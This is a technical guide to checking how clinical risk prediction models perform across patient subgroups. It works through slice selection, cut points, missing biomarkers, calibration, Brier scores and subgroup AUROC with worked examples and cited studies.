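Several answers included a reason the model might fail. A HeartRead developer explained that tracings that would suggest the disease in a person of Northern European ancestry can be normal in a young Black athlete. Patients who cannot read their discharge instructions may take their medicines wrongly and return to hospital. SendOff cannot predict this, so it would probably underestimate their risk.

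These are mostly opinions from one institution, and the researchers did not measure the tools' accuracy in the 11 groups. There was some evidence for one group, because a developer said earlier versions of SendOff had done worse for patients with mental illness, diabetes, weak immunity or frailty. An analyst slicing by length of stay can use only the number of days in hospital so far.

For the relapse model, an analyst could ask an oncologist which patients she follows more closely than the guideline requires, ask a nurse which patients' relapses the clinic tends to hear about late, and ask a data manager which patients' records began at another hospital.

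### What to slice by

**Age** affects the disease, the treatment and the number of patients available for training, and its effect on accuracy can be gradual. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* (Ngana, Wojtusiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict whether nursing home residents will need help with activities such as dressing and walking. The data covered 843,836 people. When models used an earlier assessment of the resident to predict three months ahead, the AUROC fell with each older age group, from 0.81 under age 60 to 0.72 at 80 and over. Models without the earlier assessment were weak at all ages, and nearly all of their decline came before 70.

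Separate slices for very high and low **biomarker levels** are useful. Very high values are rare, so the training data contain few of them. Low values can mislead too, since some aggressive prostate cancers release little PSA, the protein that the standard blood test measures. Laboratories also use different tests for the same marker, so one blood sample can give different results at two hospitals.

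**Treatment history** can change what an input means. A clinician at Stanford gave the example of a patient whose haemoglobin has been stable but who has just restarted a blood thinner after bleeding from the gut. LabAlert might classify another blood test as unnecessary, while the doctors would want several more days of monitoring.

**Other diseases** can do the same. Dialysis makes laboratory values swing, so another Stanford clinician thought that LabAlert might be less accurate for patients on dialysis. Patients can also be usefully grouped by reason for admission. *FAMEWS*, by Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues, includes this grouping in an audit tool for intensive care alarms, with categories such as trauma and heart disease. The size of the accuracy gap can depend on the model's inputs. In the nursing home study, the models without an earlier assessment predicted current abilities with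 an AUROC of 0.67 for residents with cancer and 0.71 for those without it. With an earlier assessment, the AUROC at three months was the same for both groups.

**Site or device** matters most when the input is an image. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find enlarged hearts on chest x-rays and tested it on 22,281 images. The heart looks larger when the x-rays pass through the chest from front to back than when they pass from back to front.

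| Slice | Images | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13,134 | 48% | 94% |
| Women | 9,127 | 46% | 93% |
| Back to front | 2,960 | 59% | 93% |
| Front to back | 16,032 | 46% | 94% |

An analyst who sliced only by sex would have found a gap of two points and missed one of 13. The direction of the x-ray may partly reflect how ill the patient is, since staff usually take front-to-back images of patients who are too sick to stand. Accuracy can also vary by scanner brand. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covers 20 products approved by Japan's regulator and found results by scanner brand for three of them. One lung nodule detector had a sensitivity of 65% on GE scanners and 69% on Canon scanners, and its false positives ranged from 1.3 to 2.0 per patient across brands.

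**Demographic groups** belong on the list because their care and their representation in training data have differed. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review, concluded that several radiology systems performed differently across racial and ethnic groups. In the x-ray study, sensitivity was unexpectedly higher for Black patients than for White patients (60% against 43%), while specificity was lower (89% against 94%).

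Models are not always less accurate for subgroups that are rare in the training data. About 97% of the patients used to train the nursing home models were men, yet the AUROC for predictions three months ahead was 0.74 for both sexes. The models lost accuracy for men and women in the new population. Some important subgroups also can't be identified from the records, so Mahamadou and colleagues recommend that hospitals add standard fields for interpreter use, preferred language and housing.

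### Setting cut points

Age and biomarker levels are continuous, so the analyst has to decide where a slice begins. A clinical cut-off, such as the upper limit of normal for a blood test, is usually a better choice than one derived from the dataset. Doctors already act on it, and it means the same thing at other hospitals if their laboratories use comparable tests. But it can leave very few patients on one side.

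Quantiles divide patients into groups of equal size, such as quarters. This avoids tiny groups, but the top quarter at a cancer centre may have much higher values of the same variable than the top quarter at a local clinic, so results from one may not apply to the other. An analyst who uses quantiles should calculate them from the training data and write the cut-offs into the plan as fixed numbers.

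Any cut point discards information because it treats all patients on the same side of it as identical. If a variable is normally distributed and has a weak linear relation to the model's error, splitting it at the median keeps 2/π, or about 64%, of the information about that relation. This loses as much information as discarding more than a third of the patients.

A poorly placed cutoff between slices can also make a serious error look smaller by averaging it with more accurate predictions. In a made-up example, 1,000 patients have a marker whose normal range ends at 5 units.

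| Marker level | Patients | Relapses expected | Relapses observed | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 600 | 60 | 60 | 1.00 |
| Over 5, up to 10 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 1.00 |
| Over 10, up to 50 | 150 | 45 | 54 | 1.20 |
| Over 50 | 50 | 15 | 30 | 2.00 |

A single slice above the normal limit would contain 400 patients and have an O/E ratio of 124 ÷ 100, or 1.24. The top quarter of patients would have a ratio of about 1.34. Both ratios suggest a moderate error, but the model predicts only half the observed risk for the 50 patients with the highest levels.

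A smooth curve is a good check on this. The analyst takes each patient's outcome (1 for a relapse, 0 for none) and subtracts the predicted risk. For a patient with a predicted risk of 20%, the difference is +0.80 after a relapse and −0.20 otherwise. Single differences are too noisy to read, so a smoothing method such as loess averages each patient's with those of others of similar age or marker level. The predictions are right on average where the curve is at zero. Among the previously treated patients in the relapse example, the average difference is 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10.

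The same method works for sensitivity. The analyst keeps only the patients who relapsed, scores each one 1 if the model flagged them and 0 if it missed them, and smooths those scores against age. Any such curve needs an uncertainty band because its ends depend on few patients.

If the curve bends sharply inside a slice, the analyst should report the curve beside the slice's figures. Moving the cut to where the curve looks worst turns a prespecified slice into an exploratory one, which needs to be confirmed with data from new patients.

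### Patients whose biomarker nobody measured

Patients without a biomarker result should form their own slice. Dropping them excludes patients the clinic will use the model on, and adding them to the normal group assumes their results would have been normal, which nobody checked.

The effect of missing test results on accuracy depends on how the model handles them. Suppose 500 patients have no result, and the model fills in a normal value and predicts a 15% risk of relapse for all of them. If 400 have normal levels and a true risk of 15%, 60 of them will relapse. If the other 100 have high levels and a true risk of 40%, another 40 will relapse. That makes 100 relapses against 75 expected, an O/E ratio of 1.33. The model misses all 100 because every prediction is below the 20% threshold.

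A patient may lack a test result because the doctor saw no need for the test, the patient was too ill to attend, or the hospital does not offer it. These groups can have very different risks, so the analyst should separate them where the records allow. The plan must also set a limit on how old a result can be, because a marker measured eight months before the index time may be of little use. A marker measured a week after the index time was not available for the prediction and counts as missing.

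Hoche and colleagues also compare how often each patient group has its measurements taken. They warn that differences in missing data between groups can bias a model even when there was a good clinical reason not to run the test.

### Overlapping and combined slices

A patient who is over 75, previously treated and without a biomarker result counts in three slices, so adding the slices together would count that patient three times. Overlap can also make the model look weak in one slice because that slice includes patients from another where the model is less accurate.

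In the relapse example, suppose 800 patients are 75 or over and half of them have been treated before. Suppose also that age has no effect on the model's errors, so the O/E ratio is 1.50 for everyone treated before and 1.00 for everyone else.

| | Patients | Expected | Observed | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 or over, treated before | 400 | 80 | 120 | 1.50 |
| 75 or over, never treated before | 400 | 70 | 70 | 1.00 |
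| All aged 75 or over | 800 | 150 | 190 | 1.27 |
| All under 75 | 3,200 | 570 | 610 | 1.07 |

The age slice looks like a problem only because it contains so many previously treated patients. Splitting it by treatment history shows this, so the plan should include a combined slice for any two patient characteristics that are likely to occur together.

Testing every pair of conditions would be a mistake because it creates many groups too small to measure accuracy in. Eight yes-or-no conditions make 28 pairs, and each pair divides the patients into four groups, for a total of 112. Conditions should be combined only for a specific reason, as they were for the young Black athletes with HeartRead.

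### What device makers publish

Someone judging a commercial model will often find no published slice results. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the public documents for 903 AI devices on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) list. Only 505 reported a clinical performance study. Of those, 145 (28.7%) gave information on sex subgroups and 117 (23.2%) on age subgroups, though not necessarily the accuracy in each group. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* applied a stricter test to 691 devices and found that only 60 (8.7%) had any assessment of bias, including 49 that covered sex and 37 that covered age.

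Ethnicity is reported even less often, and most counts cover only whether the manufacturer described who was in the study. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* cites a review of 692 devices authorised up to 2023, in which 3.6% of the summaries gave race or ethnicity. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found race or ethnicity data for 26 of 168 devices (15.5%) authorised in 2024. Reporting may be improving, though the two studies may have counted differently.

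Published studies of commercial radiology AI products provide little information on performance by patient subgroup. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, found 545 studies that tested these products. Only 77 gave both patient numbers and results by sex, age or race, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report subgroup results.

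Walston and colleagues also worked out how badly a group could be doing behind a good overall figure:

lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ group's share

The lowest possible sensitivity in a group depends on overall sensitivity and the group's share of the patients who have the outcome. Using the group's share of all patients instead gives an approximation. By that approximation, if overall sensitivity is 84%, sensitivity could be as low as 66% among women, who make up 47% of patients, and zero in a group that makes up 14%. In the relapse example, previously treated patients account for 30% of relapses and overall sensitivity is 72.5%, so the lowest possible sensitivity for them is 1 − 0.275 ÷ 0.30, or 8%. Their actual sensitivity is 55%.

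A missing result may have been measured but not published. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, point out that manufacturers submit more to the FDA than the agency publishes. A hospital can ask the manufacturer for the unpublished results before buying a model.

### What the standards and rules ask for

TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting studies of prediction models, calls for performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups as well as overall. It gives sociodemographic groups as an example and leaves the choice of others to the authors. PROBAST+AI (2025) is a tool reviewers can use to judge the risk of bias in such studies. Neither is law, though journals can require authors to follow a checklist.

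In the United States, the FDA's main guidance on AI devices was still a draft in October 2026, so its recommendations on bias are not settled policy. The agency published the draft in January 2025 and put it on its second-tier list of guidance to complete in fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that it is now among the top priorities for fiscal 2027. Even final guidance does not bind manufacturers. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, but it covers planned changes to a model after authorisation.

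According to MedTech Dive, the FDA requires developers to train AI on data that reflects the intended patients. A model that meets this requirement can still perform poorly in one group. The agency's guiding principles for machine learning also stress subgroup performance, but they do not require anyone to publish results.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to describe, when appropriate, its performance for the specific groups it is meant for. Makers must also record accuracy for those groups in their technical documentation. Many medical devices count as high-risk under the Act because they already need outside certification under EU product law.

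These duties do not apply yet. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes to the Act that the European Parliament adopted in June 2026 mainly bought time. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for others. Devices that are high-risk because of product law appear to fall under the later date. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year of full effect. Manufacturers should check the amended text, since the 2026 changes may affect medical devices in other ways.

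### A slice plan for the relapse example

The analyst writes the plan for the slices before joining the model's predictions to the outcomes, and defines each slice using only what the hospital had on file on the day treatment ended.

| Slice | Definition | Reason | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated before | Any cancer treatment completed before this one began | Surviving cancer cells may resist treatment | Risk too low |
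| Aged 75 or over | Age on the index date | Doctors often give gentler treatment; few in training data | Risk too low |
| High marker | Latest result within 60 days, above the laboratory's normal limit | Different tumour biology; extreme values are rare | Risk too low at the top of the range |
| Marker not measured | No result within those 60 days | The model has to fill in a value | Unclear; depends on why |
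| Kidney failure | Diagnosis from an earlier admission, or current dialysis | Can raise marker levels without any cancer | Risk too high |
| Follow-up at a partner hospital | Referral on file | Some relapses may never reach the records | Risk seems too high |
| Interpreter needed | Flag in the record | Patients may report symptoms late | Relapses recorded late or missed |
| Sex; ethnicity | As recorded, with "not recorded" as a group | Past differences in care; uneven training data | None assumed |
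| Treated before and 75 or over | Both conditions | The two groups overlap | Same as for treated before |
| Treated before and marker not measured | Both conditions | Two possible sources of error in one patient | Risk much too low |

The rest of the plan is a short set of rules:

- Compare each slice with its complement at the clinic's 20% threshold, using the same measures throughout.
- Draw smooth curves of error against age and marker level, and do not move the cut points afterwards.
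- Set the smallest number of relapses a slice needs before its result counts, and list any slice that falls short as untested.
- Label every slice that someone adds after seeing results as exploratory.
- Record the date, the model version and the names of the clinicians and patients who helped to choose the slices.

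## Measuring accuracy and outcomes in each slice

Every slice in the plan gets the same table, with one column for the slice and one for its complement. Most of the entries come from four counts: outcomes the model correctly predicted (true positives, TP), outcomes it missed (false negatives, FN), false alarms (false positives, FP) and patients it correctly left unflagged (true negatives, TN). The table for the relapse example is below.

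| Entry | Formula | Treated before | Never treated before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | TP + FP + FN + TN | 800 | 3,200 |
| Relapses | TP + FN | 240 | 560 |
| Event rate | (TP + FN) ÷ patients | 30.0% | 17.5% |
| Sensitivity | TP ÷ (TP + FN) | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| Specificity | TN ÷ (TN + FP) | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| Positive predictive value | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 70.2% | 45.9% |
| Relapse rate among unflagged patients | FN ÷ (FN + TN) | 17.6% | 5.0% |
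| AUROC | correctly ranked pairs ÷ all pairs of one relapse and one non-relapse | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| O/E ratio | observed relapses ÷ sum of predicted risks | 1.50 | 1.00 |

The counts belong at the top because a percentage can be based on very few people. In a slice of 800 patients with only 24 relapses, sensitivity would be based on those 24 patients, so its confidence interval would be wide.

The relapse rate among unflagged patients is worth reporting in its own row. Previously treated patients whom the model doesn't flag still have a 17.6% chance of relapse, more than three times the 5.0% chance for unflagged patients in the complement.

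The counts do not show what happened to the 108 previously treated patients whose relapses the model missed, so the analyst looks up when each relapse occurred, how the hospital found it and what followed. Suppose 70 of the 108 relapses were found only when the patient returned with symptoms, compared with 30 of the 112 missed relapses in the complement. The misses in the slice would then be worse for patients as well as more frequent, because fewer of them would be caught at routine visits.

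Measuring outcomes in each slice matters even more when the predicted outcome combines several events. *Cardiology hospital admission risk prediction* (Selder, Witteman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that estimates the chance of an unplanned cardiac admission or death within two years of an outpatient visit at Amsterdam UMC. The model ranked patients well for death alone (AUROC 0.87) and less well for admission alone (0.75). Two slices with the same sensitivity for the combined outcome could therefore differ greatly in how many of the missed patients died.

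### How a perfect model looks in two slices

Many of these measures change from slice to slice even when every predicted risk is correct. Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 10% risk and others a 30% risk, and the clinic acts on risks of 20% or higher. One slice of 1,000 patients contains mostly low-risk people and another contains mostly high-risk people.

| | Mostly low risk | Mostly high risk |
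|---|---|---|
| Patients at 10% risk | 800 | 200 |
| Patients at 30% risk | 200 | 800 |
| Event rate | 14% | 26% |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sensitivity | 43% | 92% |
| Specificity | 84% | 24% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| Accuracy | 78% | 42% |
| AUROC | 0.63 | 0.58 |

In the mostly low-risk slice, the model misses 80 of 140 events. Those 80 events occurred among 800 people whose risk really was 10%, a level at which the clinic has decided not to act. An analyst who compared sensitivities would conclude that the model fails in this slice, while one who compared accuracy or specificity would conclude that it fails in the mostly high-risk slice.

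A well-calibrated model generally has lower sensitivity at a fixed threshold in a slice where few patients have risks above that threshold. This makes the gap in the relapse example more worrying. Previously treated patients relapse more often, so a calibrated model with similar ranking ability in both groups should catch a larger share of their relapses than of other patients' relapses, but this model catches a smaller share.

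Positive predictive value depends on the event rate by its definition:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

Positive predictive value is 70% (0.165 ÷ 0.235) for previously treated patients and 46% (0.140 ÷ 0.305) for everyone else, even though sensitivity is lower for previously treated patients. If the model had reached 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity in previously treated patients too, its predictive value for them would still have been 63%, because relapse is more common among them. The remaining seven points arise because the model flags too few people, and those it does flag are mainly the clearest cases.

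### Calibration within a slice

The O/E ratio of 1.50 explains much of the poor sensitivity. Dividing the slice by predicted risk shows how. The numbers below extend the constructed example.

| Predicted risk | Patients | Expected relapses | Observed relapses | O/E ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 412 | 20 | 38 | 1.90 |
| 10% to under 20% | 200 | 30 | 70 | 2.33 |
| 20% or more | 188 | 110 | 132 | 1.20 |
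| All | 800 | 160 | 240 | 1.50 |

Most of the missed relapses, 70 of 108, occurred among the 200 patients with predicted risks between 10% and 20%. The actual relapse rate in this group was 35%, well above the level at which the clinic wants to act. If the model had given all 200 patients risks above the threshold, it would have caught 202 of the 240 relapses (84%), with 130 more false alarms.

A single O/E ratio can hide errors that cancel out. If a model predicts too low a risk for half of a slice and too high a risk for the other half, its ratio can be exactly 1. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe increasingly strict levels of checking. Mean calibration compares the average predicted risk with the event rate, as the O/E ratio does. Weak calibration adds the calibration slope, which comes from fitting this equation to the patients in the slice:

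log odds of the outcome = a + b × log odds of the predicted risk

The slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low, and a slope above 1 means they are too close together. To check whether predictions are too high or too low on average, the analyst fits the equation again with b fixed at 1. The resulting a, called the calibration intercept, should be 0. In an example from the 2019 paper, a model for blocked heart arteries had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63 when tested on 4,888 people with chest pain in Innsbruck, so its predicted risks were too high on average and too extreme.

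Predicted risks can be wrong even when the calibration slope is near 1. The ADNEX ovarian tumour model, for example, had a slope of 0.93 but predicted risks that were too low. The slope is also hard to estimate when patients in a slice have similar predicted risks, which is common when the slice is defined by a strong predictor.

Moderate calibration means that among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10% have the outcome, and the same holds at every other level of risk. The analyst checks this with a smooth curve of observed against predicted risk. A precise curve needs many patients, and the 2019 paper repeats a suggested minimum of 200 with the outcome and 200 without it. The previously treated patients meet this minimum, with 240 who relapsed and 560 who did not. Many slices will not meet it. According to the paper, it is reasonable to report only the intercept and slope for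 small datasets.

Two models can rank patients about equally well and still lead a clinic to treat very different numbers of people. A study of two million UK patients compared two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 (AUROC 0.771) and NICE Framingham (AUROC 0.776). At a 20% risk threshold, 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 qualified for treatment under QRISK2 and 206 under NICE Framingham, because NICE Framingham overestimated risk. Similarly, a single model can rank patients about equally well in two slices but overestimate risk in one of them, and comparing AUROCs would not reveal it.

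### The Brier score and the event rate

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, coded as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect. Discrimination and calibration both affect it, which makes it a tempting single figure to compare between slices. But its value also depends heavily on the event rate. A "null" prediction that gives every patient the group's event rate has a score of

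event rate × (1 − event rate)

which is 0.25 when half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 when a tenth do. A group with a rare outcome therefore gets a good score almost automatically.

In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) built a model to estimate the chance that one egg retrieval at a fertility clinic in Nanning, China, will eventually lead to a live birth. They tested it on 2,332 treatment cycles and split the results by the woman's age.

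| Age | Cycles | Predicted live birth rate | Observed live birth rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 1,261 | within 1.8 points of observed | about 45% | 0.695 |
| 35 to 37 | 446 | 33.0% | 31.2% | 0.719 |
| 38 to 40 | 322 | 22.7% | 21.7% | 0.784 |
| Over 40 | 303 | 8.3% | 9.2% | 0.712 |

The Brier score, for which lower is better, was 0.219 for women under 35 and 0.081 for women over 40. This difference does not necessarily mean that the model was far better for the older women. Predicted and observed rates agreed to within 1.8 percentage points in every age group, and Fu and colleagues attribute the difference in Brier scores to the lower event rate among older women.

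The scaled Brier score allows for this:

scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score ÷ [event rate × (1 − event rate)]

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a model that does no better than the null prediction and 1 for a perfect model. For women under 35, the null prediction would have a Brier score of about 0.248, and the model improves on it by about 12%. For women over 40, the null prediction would score about 0.084, and the model improves on it by only about 3%. This reverses the two groups' ranking by raw Brier score, but the over-40 figure is uncertain because it depends on only about 28 births.

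The O/E ratio has the opposite weakness when events are rare, because a small absolute error can look large. In the over-40 group, the model predicted about 25 births and 28 occurred. The ratio is 1.11, but the gap is less than one percentage point, which few couples would consider important.

The cardiology model from Amsterdam has the same problem with two measures. Selder and colleagues report results for 199,961 outpatient visits, including several overlapping groups. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity at every possible threshold. A higher AUPRC is better.

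| Group | Event rate | AUROC | AUPRC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe kidney disease | 42% | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Diabetes | 28% | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Aged 70 or over | 25% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| All patients | 17% | 0.77 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

The model has its best AUPRC and its worst Brier score in the same group, patients with severe kidney disease, because both measures mostly follow the event rate. The scaled Brier score is about 18% for the kidney group and 15% for all patients, so the kidney group no longer looks worse. Selder and colleagues warn against treating the differences in Brier score as miscalibration in particular groups. However, they assessed calibration only in the whole cohort, so the model could still underestimate risk in one of these groups.

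### Why slicing on a strong predictor lowers AUROC

Every group in the cardiology table has a lower AUROC than the full cohort, as do three of the four age groups in the fertility model. AUROC usually drops when a slice is defined by a variable that the model relies on. In a full population, many of the patient pairs that AUROC compares are easy to rank, such as a 78-year-old with heart failure who was admitted and a healthy 35-year-old who was not. A slice of people over 70 contains no such pairs, so the model has to rank patients who are more alike.

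Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2021), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, show how much AUROC can drop when a predictor varies less between patients. Their model has one normally distributed predictor, gives every patient's true risk and has an AUROC of 0.740. When they halve the predictor's standard deviation and change nothing else, the AUROC drops to 0.641, even though the model still gives every patient's true risk.

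A weaker link between the predictor and the outcome can produce the same drop, but in that case the model is wrong. To separate the two causes, Sadatsafavi and colleagues calculate the AUROC that the model would have if its predictions were correct. They weight patients by predicted risk instead of using the observed outcomes, so a patient with a predicted risk of 30% counts as 0.3 of a patient with the outcome and 0.7 of a patient without it.

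| Spread of the predictor | Link with the outcome | Observed AUROC | AUROC expected from the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Halved | Original | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| Original | Halved | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Halved | Halved | 0.584 | 0.641 |

This calculation is easy to repeat in every slice. If the observed and expected figures are both low, the patients in the slice are hard to tell apart. If only the observed figure is low, the model's predictions do not fit the slice. Miscalibration also changes the expected figure, so the analyst should read the comparison alongside the calibration results.

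The metabolic syndrome model in *Non-Invasive Prediction of Metabolic Syndrome Using Explainable Machine Learning* (Berdaweel, Al-Azzam and colleagues, 2026) is harder to interpret. Metabolic syndrome means having at least three of five conditions, including a large waist, high blood pressure and high blood sugar. The researchers tried to identify it in 1,674 outpatients in Jordan from 12 facts that need no blood test, such as age, weight and exercise. Body mass index (BMI) contributed most to the predictions. Their random forest model had an overall AUROC of 0.745.

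| BMI | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 0.694 | 0.629–0.760 |
| 25 to 29.9 | 0.747 | 0.705–0.785 |
| 30 or over | 0.592 | 0.543–0.639 |

Berdaweel and colleagues suggest that body measurements tell patients apart less well once nearly everyone in the group is obese, though they say their data cannot establish the reason. This explanation is plausible for the obese group, but it does not account for the whole pattern, because the overweight group covers only five BMI units and still has an AUROC as high as that of the full cohort. Alternatively, the model may simply be worse for obese patients. The event rate, O/E ratio and expected AUROC in each BMI group would help decide between these explanations, but the subgroup results include only AUROCs.

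The same study shows that AUROC is a poor guide to performance at a particular threshold. Another model, AdaBoost, had an AUROC of 0.704, but at a threshold of 50% it caught only 55 of the 1,090 patients with metabolic syndrome, because nearly all of its predicted risks were below 50%.

### When calibration should hold and when discrimination should

A model's performance can differ between two groups with different case mixes. Van Amsterdam (2025) argues in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* that the differences to expect depend on whether the model predicts an effect from its causes or a cause from its effects.

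Prognostic models usually predict an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol. A change in case mix changes how common different ages and cholesterol levels are, but not the risk of a person with a given age and cholesterol level. Calibration measures how well predictions match that risk, so it should stay the same, while discrimination should change because it depends on how varied the patients are. For example, the perfect model above has an O/E ratio of 1.00 in both slices but different AUROCs.

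Diagnostic models usually predict a cause, the disease, from its effects, such as symptoms and test results. When case mix changes in this setting, the disease becomes more or less common, but its effects in people who have it stay the same. Sensitivity and specificity depend only on those effects, so discrimination should hold while calibration changes. Suppose a test is positive in 80% of people with a disease and 20% of people without it, and a model learns its risks from a population where 20% of patients are ill.

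| | 20% have the disease | 50% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model's risk after a positive test | 50% | 50% |
| Actual risk after a positive test | 50% | 80% |
| Model's risk after a negative test | 6% | 6% |
| Actual risk after a negative test | 6% | 20% |
| O/E ratio | 1.00 | 1.79 |

If a model's discrimination and calibration both stay the same across several validation studies, the populations were probably too similar to test the model. A change in only one of these measures is better evidence that the model is robust.

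To test the idea, van Amsterdam used a public registry of cardiovascular prediction models. He found 1,170 external validations of 342 models that reported an AUROC in both the original study and the validation. For each one he calculated the relative change:

relative change = (AUROC in validation − AUROC in original study) ÷ (AUROC in original study − 0.5)

The framework predicts that this change will vary more among prognostic models than among diagnostic ones. The variance of the change was 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1).

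That result is weak evidence for half of the argument. Only 16 of the 1,170 validations tested diagnostic models, and they covered 11 models. Differences in study size could also explain part of the gap, since AUROCs from small studies vary more. The registry had no numerical calibration results, so van Amsterdam could not test whether calibration is more stable for prognostic models. He acknowledges that dividing models into prognostic and diagnostic may be too crude, since many diagnostic models use risk factors, such as age, that are not effects of the disease. Reviews of diagnostic studies do find that sensitivity and specificity vary with how common the disease is, an example of the spectrum effect.

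The same reasoning applies to slices if each slice is treated as a different clinical setting. The relapse model is prognostic, so a different case mix among previously treated patients could explain part of the small drop in AUROC. Case mix would not explain an O/E ratio of 1.50 if the model was well calibrated for every combination of its inputs. Something else must differ, such as a cause of relapse that the model leaves out, and finding it is a separate step. For a diagnostic model, by contrast, a poor O/E ratio is expected in a slice where the disease is more common, and a large drop in AUROC needs more investigation.

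### Ranking within a slice and across all patients

A slice's AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients within that slice. Halving the predicted risk of every previously treated patient would leave that slice's AUROC unchanged. But clinics usually apply one threshold or priority list to everybody, so those patients would rank below others with a lower true risk.

A cross-group AUROC captures this. It is the chance that a patient from one group who has the outcome scores above a patient from another group who does not. With three groups there are nine figures, counting the three within-group ones, and with ten groups there are 100. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, propose a single figure per group instead. Their group-level AUROC uses every pair with at least one member from the group:

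group-level AUROC = correctly ranked pairs with at least one member in the group ÷ all such pairs

They define a group-level concordance index in the same way. Concordance is related to AUROC but accounts for time. It is the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier had the higher predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues used the US health records of 166,088 people to apply both measures to PREVENT, an equation that estimates the ten-year risk of heart attack and similar events.

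| Group | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.789 | 0.775 | 0.777 | 0.785 |
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |

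The within-group measures differ very little by race and ethnicity. The group-level measures differ more, which is the paper's main point, but concordance and AUROC show opposite patterns. Hispanic and Asian patients have the highest group-level concordance and the lowest group-level AUROC in their comparisons. For people with public insurance, group-level concordance is lower than within-group concordance, while group-level AUROC is much higher than within-group AUROC. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical" and leave the statistical properties of the measures to later work. Differences in follow-up may partly explain the disagreement, since concordance compares a person who has an event only with people who have longer follow-up.

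A second weakness is that the group-level measure combines two kinds of comparison that can cancel out. When a model underestimates the risk of a group, members who have the outcome rank too low against outsiders, which lowers the figure. Members who do not have the outcome also rank low against outsiders who do, which raises it. The relapse example shows this even with a crude ranking that uses only whether the model flagged each patient. (Such a ranking gives lower AUROCs than the full scores.)

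| Patient who relapsed | Patient who did not relapse | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Treated before | Treated before | 0.725 |
| Treated before | Never treated before | 0.675 |
| Never treated before | Treated before | 0.850 |
| Never treated before | Never treated before | 0.800 |

The model does poorly at ranking previously treated patients who relapse against everyone else, with an AUROC of 0.675. The group-level AUROC for previously treated patients is 0.73, slightly better than the within-group figure of 0.725, so an analyst who looked only at the group-level figure would miss the problem. When a clinic ranks all its patients on one list, the analyst should report the two cross-group AUROCs comparing each slice with the rest of the patients.

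### Which measures to report

In their review of 32 measures, Van Calster and colleagues recommend a core set of four items for any model that supports medical decisions:

- the AUROC;
- a smoothed calibration plot;
- a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, across a range of reasonable thresholds;
- a plot of the predicted risks, drawn separately for patients with and without the outcome.

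They allow sensitivity reported with specificity, or positive predictive value reported with negative predictive value, as descriptive additions. They advise against 15 of the 32 measures, including accuracy and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. They also suggest separate calibration plots for subgroups, and plotted ADNEX's calibration by menopausal status.

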